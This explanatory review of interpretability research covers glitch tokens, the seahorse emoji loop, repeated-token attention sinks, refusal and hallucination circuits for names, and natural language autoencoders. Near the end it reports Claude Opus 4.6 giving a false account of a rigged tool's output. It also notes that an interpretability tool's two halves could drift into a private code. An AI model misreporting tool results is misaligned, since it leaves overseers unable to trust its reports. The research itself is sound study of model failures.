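If several causes are at work, more than one pattern should appear. The researcher would need a few hundred pairs on which the two ways of ordering disagree, such as 6.7 and 6.12, and others on which they agree, such as 9.85 and 9.3. A change that only makes the model favour shorter numbers would improve its accuracy on the first group and reduce it on the second. She should also present each pair in both orders, because Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that two models asked to compare numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580 almost always chose whichever came second. Feeding in "1" and "1" is unusual for Llama, so she should also check that splitting other numbers in the same way does no harm.

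Yuchi and colleagues' method could also show where the error arises. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly only 55% of the time, but a probe could read the right answer from its activations 95% of the time. If a probe could do the same for 9.8 and 9.11, the model's activations would already contain the necessary information, and the error would arise in how the model uses it to answer. However, the probe might be doing part of the comparison itself, since even a very simple probe can subtract one number's size from another's. The researcher would therefore have to alter the activations along the direction that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes.

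She could test whether the heads act through the neurons by repeating Sandoval's repair on all the failing pairs, aligning the two prompts so that each head's output goes to the word it came from. Sandoval matched positions by counting from the start, so the extra "Q:" shifted everything after it. She would use random sets of eight heads, regardless of whether they are even- or odd-numbered, and record how active the Bible and date neurons were before and after the repair. If the repair works by changing the context, those neurons should become less active, and holding them at their level from the failing run should bring the error back. If the answer stays correct, the heads must be affecting the comparison in some other way.

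## Why can a single word or symbol derail a model?

The 9.11 error involves several tokens and may involve several parts of the network. Other failures depend on a single word or symbol, and their causes seem to lie near the network's input and output, where it looks up a vector for each token it reads and scores the tokens it could write next. In early 2023, people found that GPT models could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". In September 2025, users found that chatbots answered requests for a seahorse emoji with one wrong emoji after another. Some models also drift into unrelated text when users ask them to repeat a word over and over.

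### Tokens the model has hardly ever read

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of tokens, now known as glitch tokens, that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. In one case, the model reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made replies vary under settings that should have given the same reply every time. OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, but some of its other models still responded strangely to the tokens.

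A glitch token enters the vocabulary before the network's training begins. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A string can get its own token even if it occurs in only one file. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to show how long variable names can be in Java. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces other tokens, such as "quickShipAvailable" and the misspelled "ItemThumnailImage", to the code behind an online shop. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 still has a token for "TheNitrome", which was a step in building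 "TheNitromeFan", although the longer token now replaces it in most text.

Developers then train the network on a different and usually much larger body of text. If the string is rare or absent there, the network has a vector for the token but few or no examples to learn it from. This affects both the input and output ends of the network.

At the input end, training adjusts a token's vector, called its embedding, only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the network's numbers slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never appears gets the shrinkage and nothing else:

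e(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t × e(0)

Here e(0) is the random starting vector, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and t is the number of steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the embedding keeps about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps. When a user later types the string, the residual stream at that position starts with almost nothing to identify the string, so an attention head that normally copies words has little to copy.

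At the output end, training changes every token's row in the unembedding matrix at every step. In the simplest form of training, the change to row i is

Δw(i) = η × (y(i) − p(i)) × h

where h is the network's final vector, p(i) is the probability it gave to token i, and y(i) is 1 if that token really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never comes next, y(i) is always 0, so each step pushes its row a little further away from h. The rows of unused tokens all drift in much the same direction, and their logits become very low. So even a model that could tell which glitch token it had read would be unlikely to write it. It could in principle spell the string out in smaller tokens, but it has had hardly any text from which to learn the spelling.

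### Finding glitch tokens in the weights

Since both effects leave traces in the weights, Land and Bartolo could look for glitch tokens before running the model on any prompt. Most models have separate tables for input and output. For these, they ranked all tokens by the length of their embeddings, shortest first. For models that use one table for both, they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, which gave a reference vector u, and ranked tokens by their cosine distance from it:

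C(i) = 1 − (w(i) · u) / (‖w(i)‖ × ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that a token's row points in the same direction as the rows of the unused tokens. The researchers then tested each token in the top 2% of the ranking, using prompts that lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. If the model gave the token a probability below 1% in every prompt, they counted it as confirmed.

They typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, which came to 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, it was 556 of 2,540. The counts also support the proposed cause, because several models share a vocabulary but learned from different text:

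| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from the same text the model was trained on, has very few glitch tokens. OLMo reuses that vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has many more. SolidGoldMagikarp tested as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

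Training text alone can't explain the failures. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800. Some networks evidently handle poorly trained tokens better than others, or at least do better on this test. The ranking also depends on how developers train a model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so its embedding lengths were little help and Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output rows.

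More recent work reads other information from the same weights. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, to the unembedding matrix W:

W = Σ σ(k) u(k) v(k)ᵀ

If the network's final vector is v(k), the logits are σ(k) times the entries of u(k), so the tokens with the largest entries in u(k) are the ones this direction favours. The calculation takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model. In GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the resulting groups of tokens gave clues to what text the developers had trained on and how they had selected it. Such a group might point to an unusual part of the training data, but finding out whether any of its tokens causes trouble still requires prompting the model.

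The weights don't reveal how a model will misbehave. A short embedding suggests that the model will fail to repeat the token, but gives no reason to expect an insult. The replies may vary because the input provides little information about what should follow, leaving near-ties between possible next tokens that rounding on the server decides, but this is a guess.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, has no seahorse emoji. Many people are certain they remember one, and Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* treats this as a classic shared false memory. The title refers to a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, a discovery described in Sephton's *Long time no sea* (2026).

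Chatbots' trouble with the seahorse emoji became famous through a post about ChatGPT on September 6, 2025, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025). heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that Claude did little better than GPT-5. In one long reply on the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, a model prints a unicorn, a lobster, a shark and many other emoji. It writes several times that it has found the seahorse and gives the code U+1F9AB, which belongs to the beaver.

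Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, applied the logit lens to the problem in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). According to Spicker's summary of the result in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers contain something that works like "seahorse + emoji". The network would presumably prepare to write a real emoji, such as a horse, in the same way. According to the explanation reproduced in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), the output step then compares this vector with each token's vector, finds no exact match, and selects the closest token.

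An invented example with three numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the final vector has 1 for "sea creature", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji". A token's logit is the sum of the products:

| Possible output | Sea creature | Horse | Emoji | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tropical fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

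The horse and the fish tie for first place, so a small difference between models or chance in sampling would decide which one appears.

The missing-token explanation is slightly simplified, because a model can write an emoji in pieces, even a new or rare one that has no single token. Computers store this kind of emoji as four bytes, and the horse, the tropical fish and the dragon share the first three. After a model has written those three bytes, 64 characters remain possible. Nearly all of them are animals, and none is a seahorse. The model may therefore start writing an animal emoji before the specific animal is determined.

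Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. After promising a seahorse and producing a horse, it is likely to write a correction, such as "wait, that's a horse". The correction usually leads to another attempt, in which the network prepares the same nonexistent emoji again. Spicker points out that the model corrects itself by recognising that the animal is wrong, which does not show that the right one is unavailable. The loop stops if the model happens to write that no such emoji exists, gives up, or runs out of space.

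The transcripts show the loop, and the logit lens shows which tokens the late activations favour. The link between the two is an inference, because lens readings are only suggestive, as *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cautions. A causal test could weaken the "horse" part of the vector and check whether fish replace the horses. A stronger test would combine the unembedding row for "seahorse" with the part that emoji rows have in common, and add the result to the unembedding matrix as the row for an invented seahorse token. If the account is right, the model should print the new token without further training.

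*LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two guesses by Vogel about why models say the seahorse emoji exists. Models may be repeating a belief that is common in their training data, or they may be generalising from other sea animals that do have emoji. The two guesses lead to different predictions about an animal such as the platypus, which also has no emoji, but few people claim to remember one. If models learned the error from people, they should mostly say correctly that there is no platypus emoji.

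Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output vocabulary is lacking, so better facts or a search tool would not help. That seems wrong, because "there is a seahorse emoji" is a false statement about the world, and a model that knows the emoji doesn't exist has no need to print it. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an undated page by Opper, polled GPT-5.4 and four other models, and all five answered no. One of them, Sonar Pro, cited a page on Emojipedia. Spicker also compares the seahorse with the rare word "ununderstandable", which models reportedly mishandle. But a model can write that word from common pieces, so a gap in the vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause.

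The poll offered "no" as an option, whereas a request for the emoji implies that it exists. When models were asked to "give me the sea horse emoji" in examples on Artificial Analysis's site, one replied that there was no such emoji and suggested a horse and a wave. Another began with "Yes!" and printed a merperson before saying that there was no sea horse emoji. Newer models seem more likely to have this information, but five answers to a yes-or-no question don't establish that they always use it when someone asks for the emoji.

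### Repeating one word many times

The third failure occurs with ordinary words. When a user asks them to repeat one many times, some models write it for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In one example from *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA-1 went from repeating "poem" to writing about how the United States changed in the 19th century.

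They blame a mechanism that is useful in normal text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that has nothing to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere. In most models much of it goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. What the heads read from that token adds very little to the stream, so it is a safe place for spare attention. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates the sink in two stages:

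1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads favour tokens other than the one they are working on. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so the layer's output there is different from its output elsewhere. One neuron in the same layer separates first tokens from all others perfectly.
2. In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark by writing very large values into the residual stream at that position. In later layers, many heads then attend to it.

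The first stage detects a token that can attend only to itself, rather than the start of a text as such, and a long run of one word produces nearly the same result. In the first layer, the vector a head reads from a position depends only on the token there, because these models use position information only to calculate the attention weights. If every position holds "poem", the head reads the same vector from all of them, so whatever the weights are, it produces the same output as for a single "poem" at the start of a text.

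The instruction before the run of words normally prevents this, but its influence shrinks as the run grows. Suppose the instruction has ten tokens and each draws 20 times as much attention as each "poem". After n repeats, the instruction gets 200 / (200 + n) of the attention, which is 95% after ten repeats, 17% after 1,000 and 5% after 4,000. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that as n grows without limit, the network's vector for the last repeat approaches the vector for the word on its own.

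After enough repeats, the repeated tokens resemble a first token closely enough to activate the two neurons, and they receive attention that should go to the instruction and the recent text. Inducing a sink took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in a 7B Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The evidence is strongest for the middle of this chain. When Yona and colleagues set the neurons to zero, the abnormally large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated words. They found neurons with the same role in all four models, although the way the first layer marks the token was specific to Llama 2. Their evidence for the last step, from misplaced attention to a change of subject, is the effect of their repair on a few examples.

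The repair changes the activation of one neuron in Llama 2. While the model reads a prompt, the software records the neuron's activation at the second token, which is a normal value for a token that isn't first. It then writes this value over the neuron's activation at every later position, including each new token the model writes. The first token remains a sink, and no other token can become one through this neuron. In the paper's example, the patched model kept repeating "company" as instructed.

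Yona and colleagues ran three patched models on five standard tests to look for side effects. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral's fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The largest drop for any model was 1.8 points, for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for Llama 2, but the consistent drops in Mistral's scores suggest that the patch slightly worsens its performance. They also acknowledge that the patch does not fix the underlying weakness. The first layer still produces almost the same vector after 2,000 repeats as after 1,000, so a patched model would probably still lose count.

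### Which account predicts new cases?

Land and Bartolo checked their ranking of suspected glitch tokens by testing all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo v1.7. Of the 191 that failed, 175 (92%) were among the 993 tokens (2%) they had ranked as most suspect using the model's weights. About one in six of these suspects failed, compared with one in 3,000 of the other tokens. OLMo's training data is public, so they could also check the cause, and the rankings closely followed how often each token had appeared in training.

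The predictions also held for models whose weights were secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a vocabulary that some open models share or extend, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of candidate glitch tokens to test. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. For Claude 2.1, they had only the published vocabulary of its predecessor, Claude 2, so they searched it for long tokens that were fragments of even longer ones. Some of these also caused problems. None seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a new vocabulary. GPT-4o's new vocabulary has its own glitch tokens, including strings from Chinese advertisements.

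The explanation for repeated words identifies a type of input that can derail a model, but it predicts individual cases less reliably. Yona and colleagues tested Llama 2 with the tokens of "Another one bites the dust", each repeated 1,200 times. "Another", "bit" and "dust" never became sinks, and the researchers do not know why. They proved that the vectors eventually converge, but not how many repeats a given model or word will need. They also used the mechanism to find some texts that activate the same neurons without any exact repetition, which would have been hard to guess from the original failure. They did not measure how often such texts change what the model writes.

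The seahorse account predicts the least. It implies that a model will print a wrong emoji whenever it tries to write one that doesn't exist, but the logit lens doesn't identify in advance which missing emoji a model will treat as real. Asking the model about each one would be quicker than examining its activations.

Glitch tokens are unusually easy to predict because each fault lies in a single vocabulary entry, and a program can check every entry in minutes. Most arbitrary failures come from combinations of well-trained tokens, such as a reworded question, and there are far too many combinations to check this way.

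## Why does a model invent facts about some people and decline to discuss others?

Most people's names consist of well-trained tokens, so checking the vocabulary can't show which people a chatbot will invent facts about and which it will decline to discuss. A hallucination is a made-up statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations about people seem to occur partly because the network responds to whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the network lacks the fact the user wants.

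### Declining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with a name it had no facts about, the model continued with "Pickleball". This was a sensible continuation, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

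The attribution graph for the apology has two competing paths. Features for sports promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they get their input from features that are active in any chat between a user and an assistant. "Unknown name" features strengthen them and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

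A familiar name switches off the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the first two groups. The path to the answer "Basketball" then has little competition.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | New reply |
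|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | An invention |
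| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Inhibit "known answer" features | A refusal, if the change is strong enough |

The last two rows are about real people. Batson is one of the study's authors, and the model said it could not confidently name a paper of his. Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher, and the model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. His name activated several of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though more weakly.

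Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the "can't answer" features start with a strength of 5, and the path that produces a plausible guess has a strength of 3. Batson's name doesn't reduce the 5, so the model declines. Jordan's name reduces it to 0, so the model answers. Karpathy's name reduces it to 2, which is less than 3, so the model guesses, whether or not it can recall one of his papers.

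The third row of the table doesn't fit the account, because activating the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model towards a refusal. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal activations, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. More generally, their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy reply is therefore good evidence that an invention can arise this way, but it can't show how many of Haiku's inventions do.

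### Related features in Gemma

Haiku's weights are secret, but there is similar evidence from open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the model complete facts about each one. If it got at least two facts right, they counted the name as known, and if it got all of them wrong, as unknown. They discarded the rest. Then they recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

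s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two. For features that detect unknown names, the share of known names is subtracted from the share of unknown ones. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the highest-ranked. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

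They then asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the activations made it refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so these results are weak evidence about normal use. Removing the "unknown" direction is a better test. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in that direction.

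The SAEs learned their features from the base model. Since these features also controlled refusals in the chat version, chat training probably used a distinction the network already had. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, which carry facts from a name to the end of the question, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore both promote a refusal and stop the network from retrieving facts. Anthropic's graphs could not have shown this effect on attention because they hold attention fixed.

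A test on a newer model gave larger effects in both directions. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The model declined to discuss 24% of the well-known athletes and 73% of the obscure and invented ones. When its activations were pushed away from familiarity, it declined to discuss any of the well-known athletes. When they were pushed towards familiarity, it never declined to discuss the obscure and invented ones, and fluently made up biographies. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and mostly garbled the text. However, Brzezinka derived the familiarity direction from the same athletes and applied it at every position, including the words of the reply, so the test doesn't show that the model's normal response to a name works this way.

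There may also be no single direction to find. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart could each turn most of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal, and Kazei got the same rate by making the model begin with those words. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the direction that best detects inventions about nonexistent things with the one that best controls them, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.12 to 0.20.

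### Why an unfamiliar name doesn't always lead to a refusal

A model's activations can indicate that a name is unfamiliar even when the model invents an answer. Brzezinka asked one model from each of four families about real and invented Polish names. Qwen3-14B and two models adapted to Polish never declined in 1,600 answers each. Yet a probe on their activations gave a real name a higher familiarity score than an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Part of that could come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the name reached 79%.

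Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four models that declined. It did so in 52% to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues found that an older Gemma chat model refused almost all their questions about basketball players. When a model refuses to discuss a person but answers confidently about an equally obscure town, the cause may be its training on how to talk about people.

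Other cues can also trigger a refusal. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, and it declined 147 of them. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events mentioned a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Unlike Haiku, which declines by default, this model seems to answer by default.

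Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision without relying on names. Their questions had no definite answer, or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the reply begins, they measured

Δ = (highest logit of a token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of a token that starts an admission of not knowing)

In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The network's parts tended to push Δ towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. The push towards declining came late and was often too weak to outweigh the earlier one.

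This may only appear to conflict with a model that declines by default. Δ counts only what each part adds directly to the scores of the output tokens, so "can't answer" features in the middle of a network might not show up in it until later layers act on them. The study's labels also need care, because when Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts they had classed as promoting an answer, the models became more likely to answer. They had classed parts by how differently each one acted on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by how strongly it pushed towards answering.

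Transluce used Monitor to examine an example of the opposite mistake. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to say who Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on attacking machine learning systems, is, although neurons for his field were active. In terms of the Haiku circuit, his name had some associations but not enough to suppress the refusal. These active neurons don't show that Llama was withholding what it knew, because a link between a surname and a field is much less than a biography. A model that answered from such a link alone might invent facts, as Haiku did for Karpathy.

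Users also can't easily guess which names a model will recognise. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 leading models on 4,685 people and things, and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the question didn't give away. On average, 87% of the models recognised an open-source software project, 40% a working researcher, 12% an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and 9% a person credited as an author on GPT-5's system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model). Recognition depended mostly on whether the name was linked to a well-known named work, so models can be less likely to recognise someone with an impressive career than a piece of software.

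### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Another group of studies starts from the false answers and looks for neurons that accompany them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had six models answer trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever admitting ignorance. For each neuron j, they measured its share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

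contribution of j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole MLP layer‖

They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that left it using fewer than one in a thousand neurons. On new trivia questions, it was correct 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was correct 83% of the time.

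The classifier also did well on questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". It scored 97% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though only 43% for the 8-billion one. Such questions have no right answer, so this test may favour a classifier that flags answers readily. Random neurons reached 81% on the same test in one Mistral model.

When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally complied more with users in other ways too. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when challenged, and followed harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply. If so, they could counteract the "can't answer" features, but this is speculative because the evidence for each comes from different models. As with Ferrando and colleagues' features, the neurons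 were already predictive in the base models.

Later tests gave mixed results on how well these neurons generalize. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers of this kind on six subjects in five models. Within a subject, a classifier scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 78% of the time. On other subjects, this fell to 56%, close to chance. But their tasks included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, and mislabeling a news item is different from inventing a fact. The method transfers better between sets of factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for Gemma 3 4B on trivia, and it ranked biomedical answers correctly 87% of the time.

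Cavus and colleagues doubt that the chosen neurons are special. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma 3 4B were highly correlated with others it had not selected, and retraining on resampled data often gave a different selection. Switching off the nine neurons selected for trivia lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The neurons are useful for predicting false answers to factual questions, but these results are weak evidence that they produce those answers.

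### Which false statements the mechanism covers

The known-entity mechanism can explain why models that have learned to decline when a name is unfamiliar invent facts about named people, places and works. It cannot explain why a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, because that claim contains no name to recognise, or why a model's summary misreports a document. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their account.

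A model may recognise a named entity such as a city, have its population stored and still give the wrong number. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of such errors by excluding refusals and comparing the activations before right and wrong answers. When right and wrong answers were compared in pairs, the best feature in one Gemma chat model was more active before the wrong one 73% of the time. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "not disclosed", so it seems to represent missing information in general. A chatbot that declined whenever the feature was active would avoid some false answers but also withhold many correct ones.

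## Why did frontier models switch language, ignore a tool, insist on a wrong answer or mention goblins?

Researchers who study open models can inspect every activation, but they usually can't see the training data. A company that trains a model has access to both, along with the rewards it used and earlier versions of the network, so it can investigate both where a failure came from and what the network does when it occurs. In 2026, Anthropic published investigations of three strange behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI published an investigation of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. Anthropic inspected activations in all three cases, while OpenAI reported comparing only outputs, rewards and training data.

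### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives the example of a person in distress who writes at 3 a.m. that they are drinking vodka and their mother is asleep in the next room. The model answers in Russian. This behaviour came from training, unlike the foreign text that server faults put into some replies in 2025.

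The word "vodka" seems the obvious cause. To test this, the researchers used a tool that the system card calls an activation oracle to find out what the network represented at each word of the message. The tool was apparently an early version of the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described three months later.

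### Turning an activation into text

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. One round trip works like this:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and save its residual-stream vector h at one token, in one layer. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to length one.
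2. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with a scaled copy of h, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads these passages. A learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
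4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose h had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the estimate was (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If that were the typical error, and guessing the average typically gave an error of 0.4, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.8. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

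The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they receive a higher reward. The reward is higher the closer the reconstructor's output is to h.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions did become garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style. An NLA's fluent English thus comes from another model's guesses about what activations contain,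 which matters when judging how far to trust it.

### From the word "next" to the training data

According to Anthropic, the description at "next", the sixth word of the distressed message, already stated that the text opened with Russian. The description at "sitting" mentioned "broken English, likely translated from Russian". Both words come before "vodka", so "vodka" could not have affected either activation.

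The verbalizer is a copy of an early Opus 4.6, so it might have shared that model's tendency to find signs of Russian in English text. An SAE provided an independent check. A feature for Russia, which raises the scores of tokens such as "Russia" and "Moscow", was also active at "next". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. Anyone with access to the early version could have run this last test without examining the model's internals.

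The researchers repeated the analysis on five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply, long before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that named foreign languages at random would often have mentioned the wrong ones.

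Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the network looked so hard for a user's native language because of faulty examples in its fine-tuning data, the prompts and replies on which developers train a chatbot. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. The researchers later found examples that matched this description.

Training on such examples rewards a network for detecting translations, because it reduces −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct next token. Suppose that one English prompt in 1,000 has a Russian reply. If the network can't distinguish those prompts from the rest, it would give a Russian opening a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9 on each of those examples. If slightly odd phrasing lets it raise the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. The network therefore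 learns to respond to traces of Russian in English, and an English speaker who writes that way can also trigger a Russian reply.

The evidence for this origin is that the data match the hypothesis. A firmer test would be to correct the faulty pairs, repeat that stage of training and count the language switches. A developer could have found the pairs without an NLA by searching for English prompts with foreign replies, but this would also have turned up many legitimate translation requests. The NLA's descriptions helped narrow the search to prompts that were themselves translations.

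### The tool that returned 492

Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but told it to report results accurately. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The user got the right number but a false account of what the tool had returned, which would be more harmful if the tool had reported a failed safety check.

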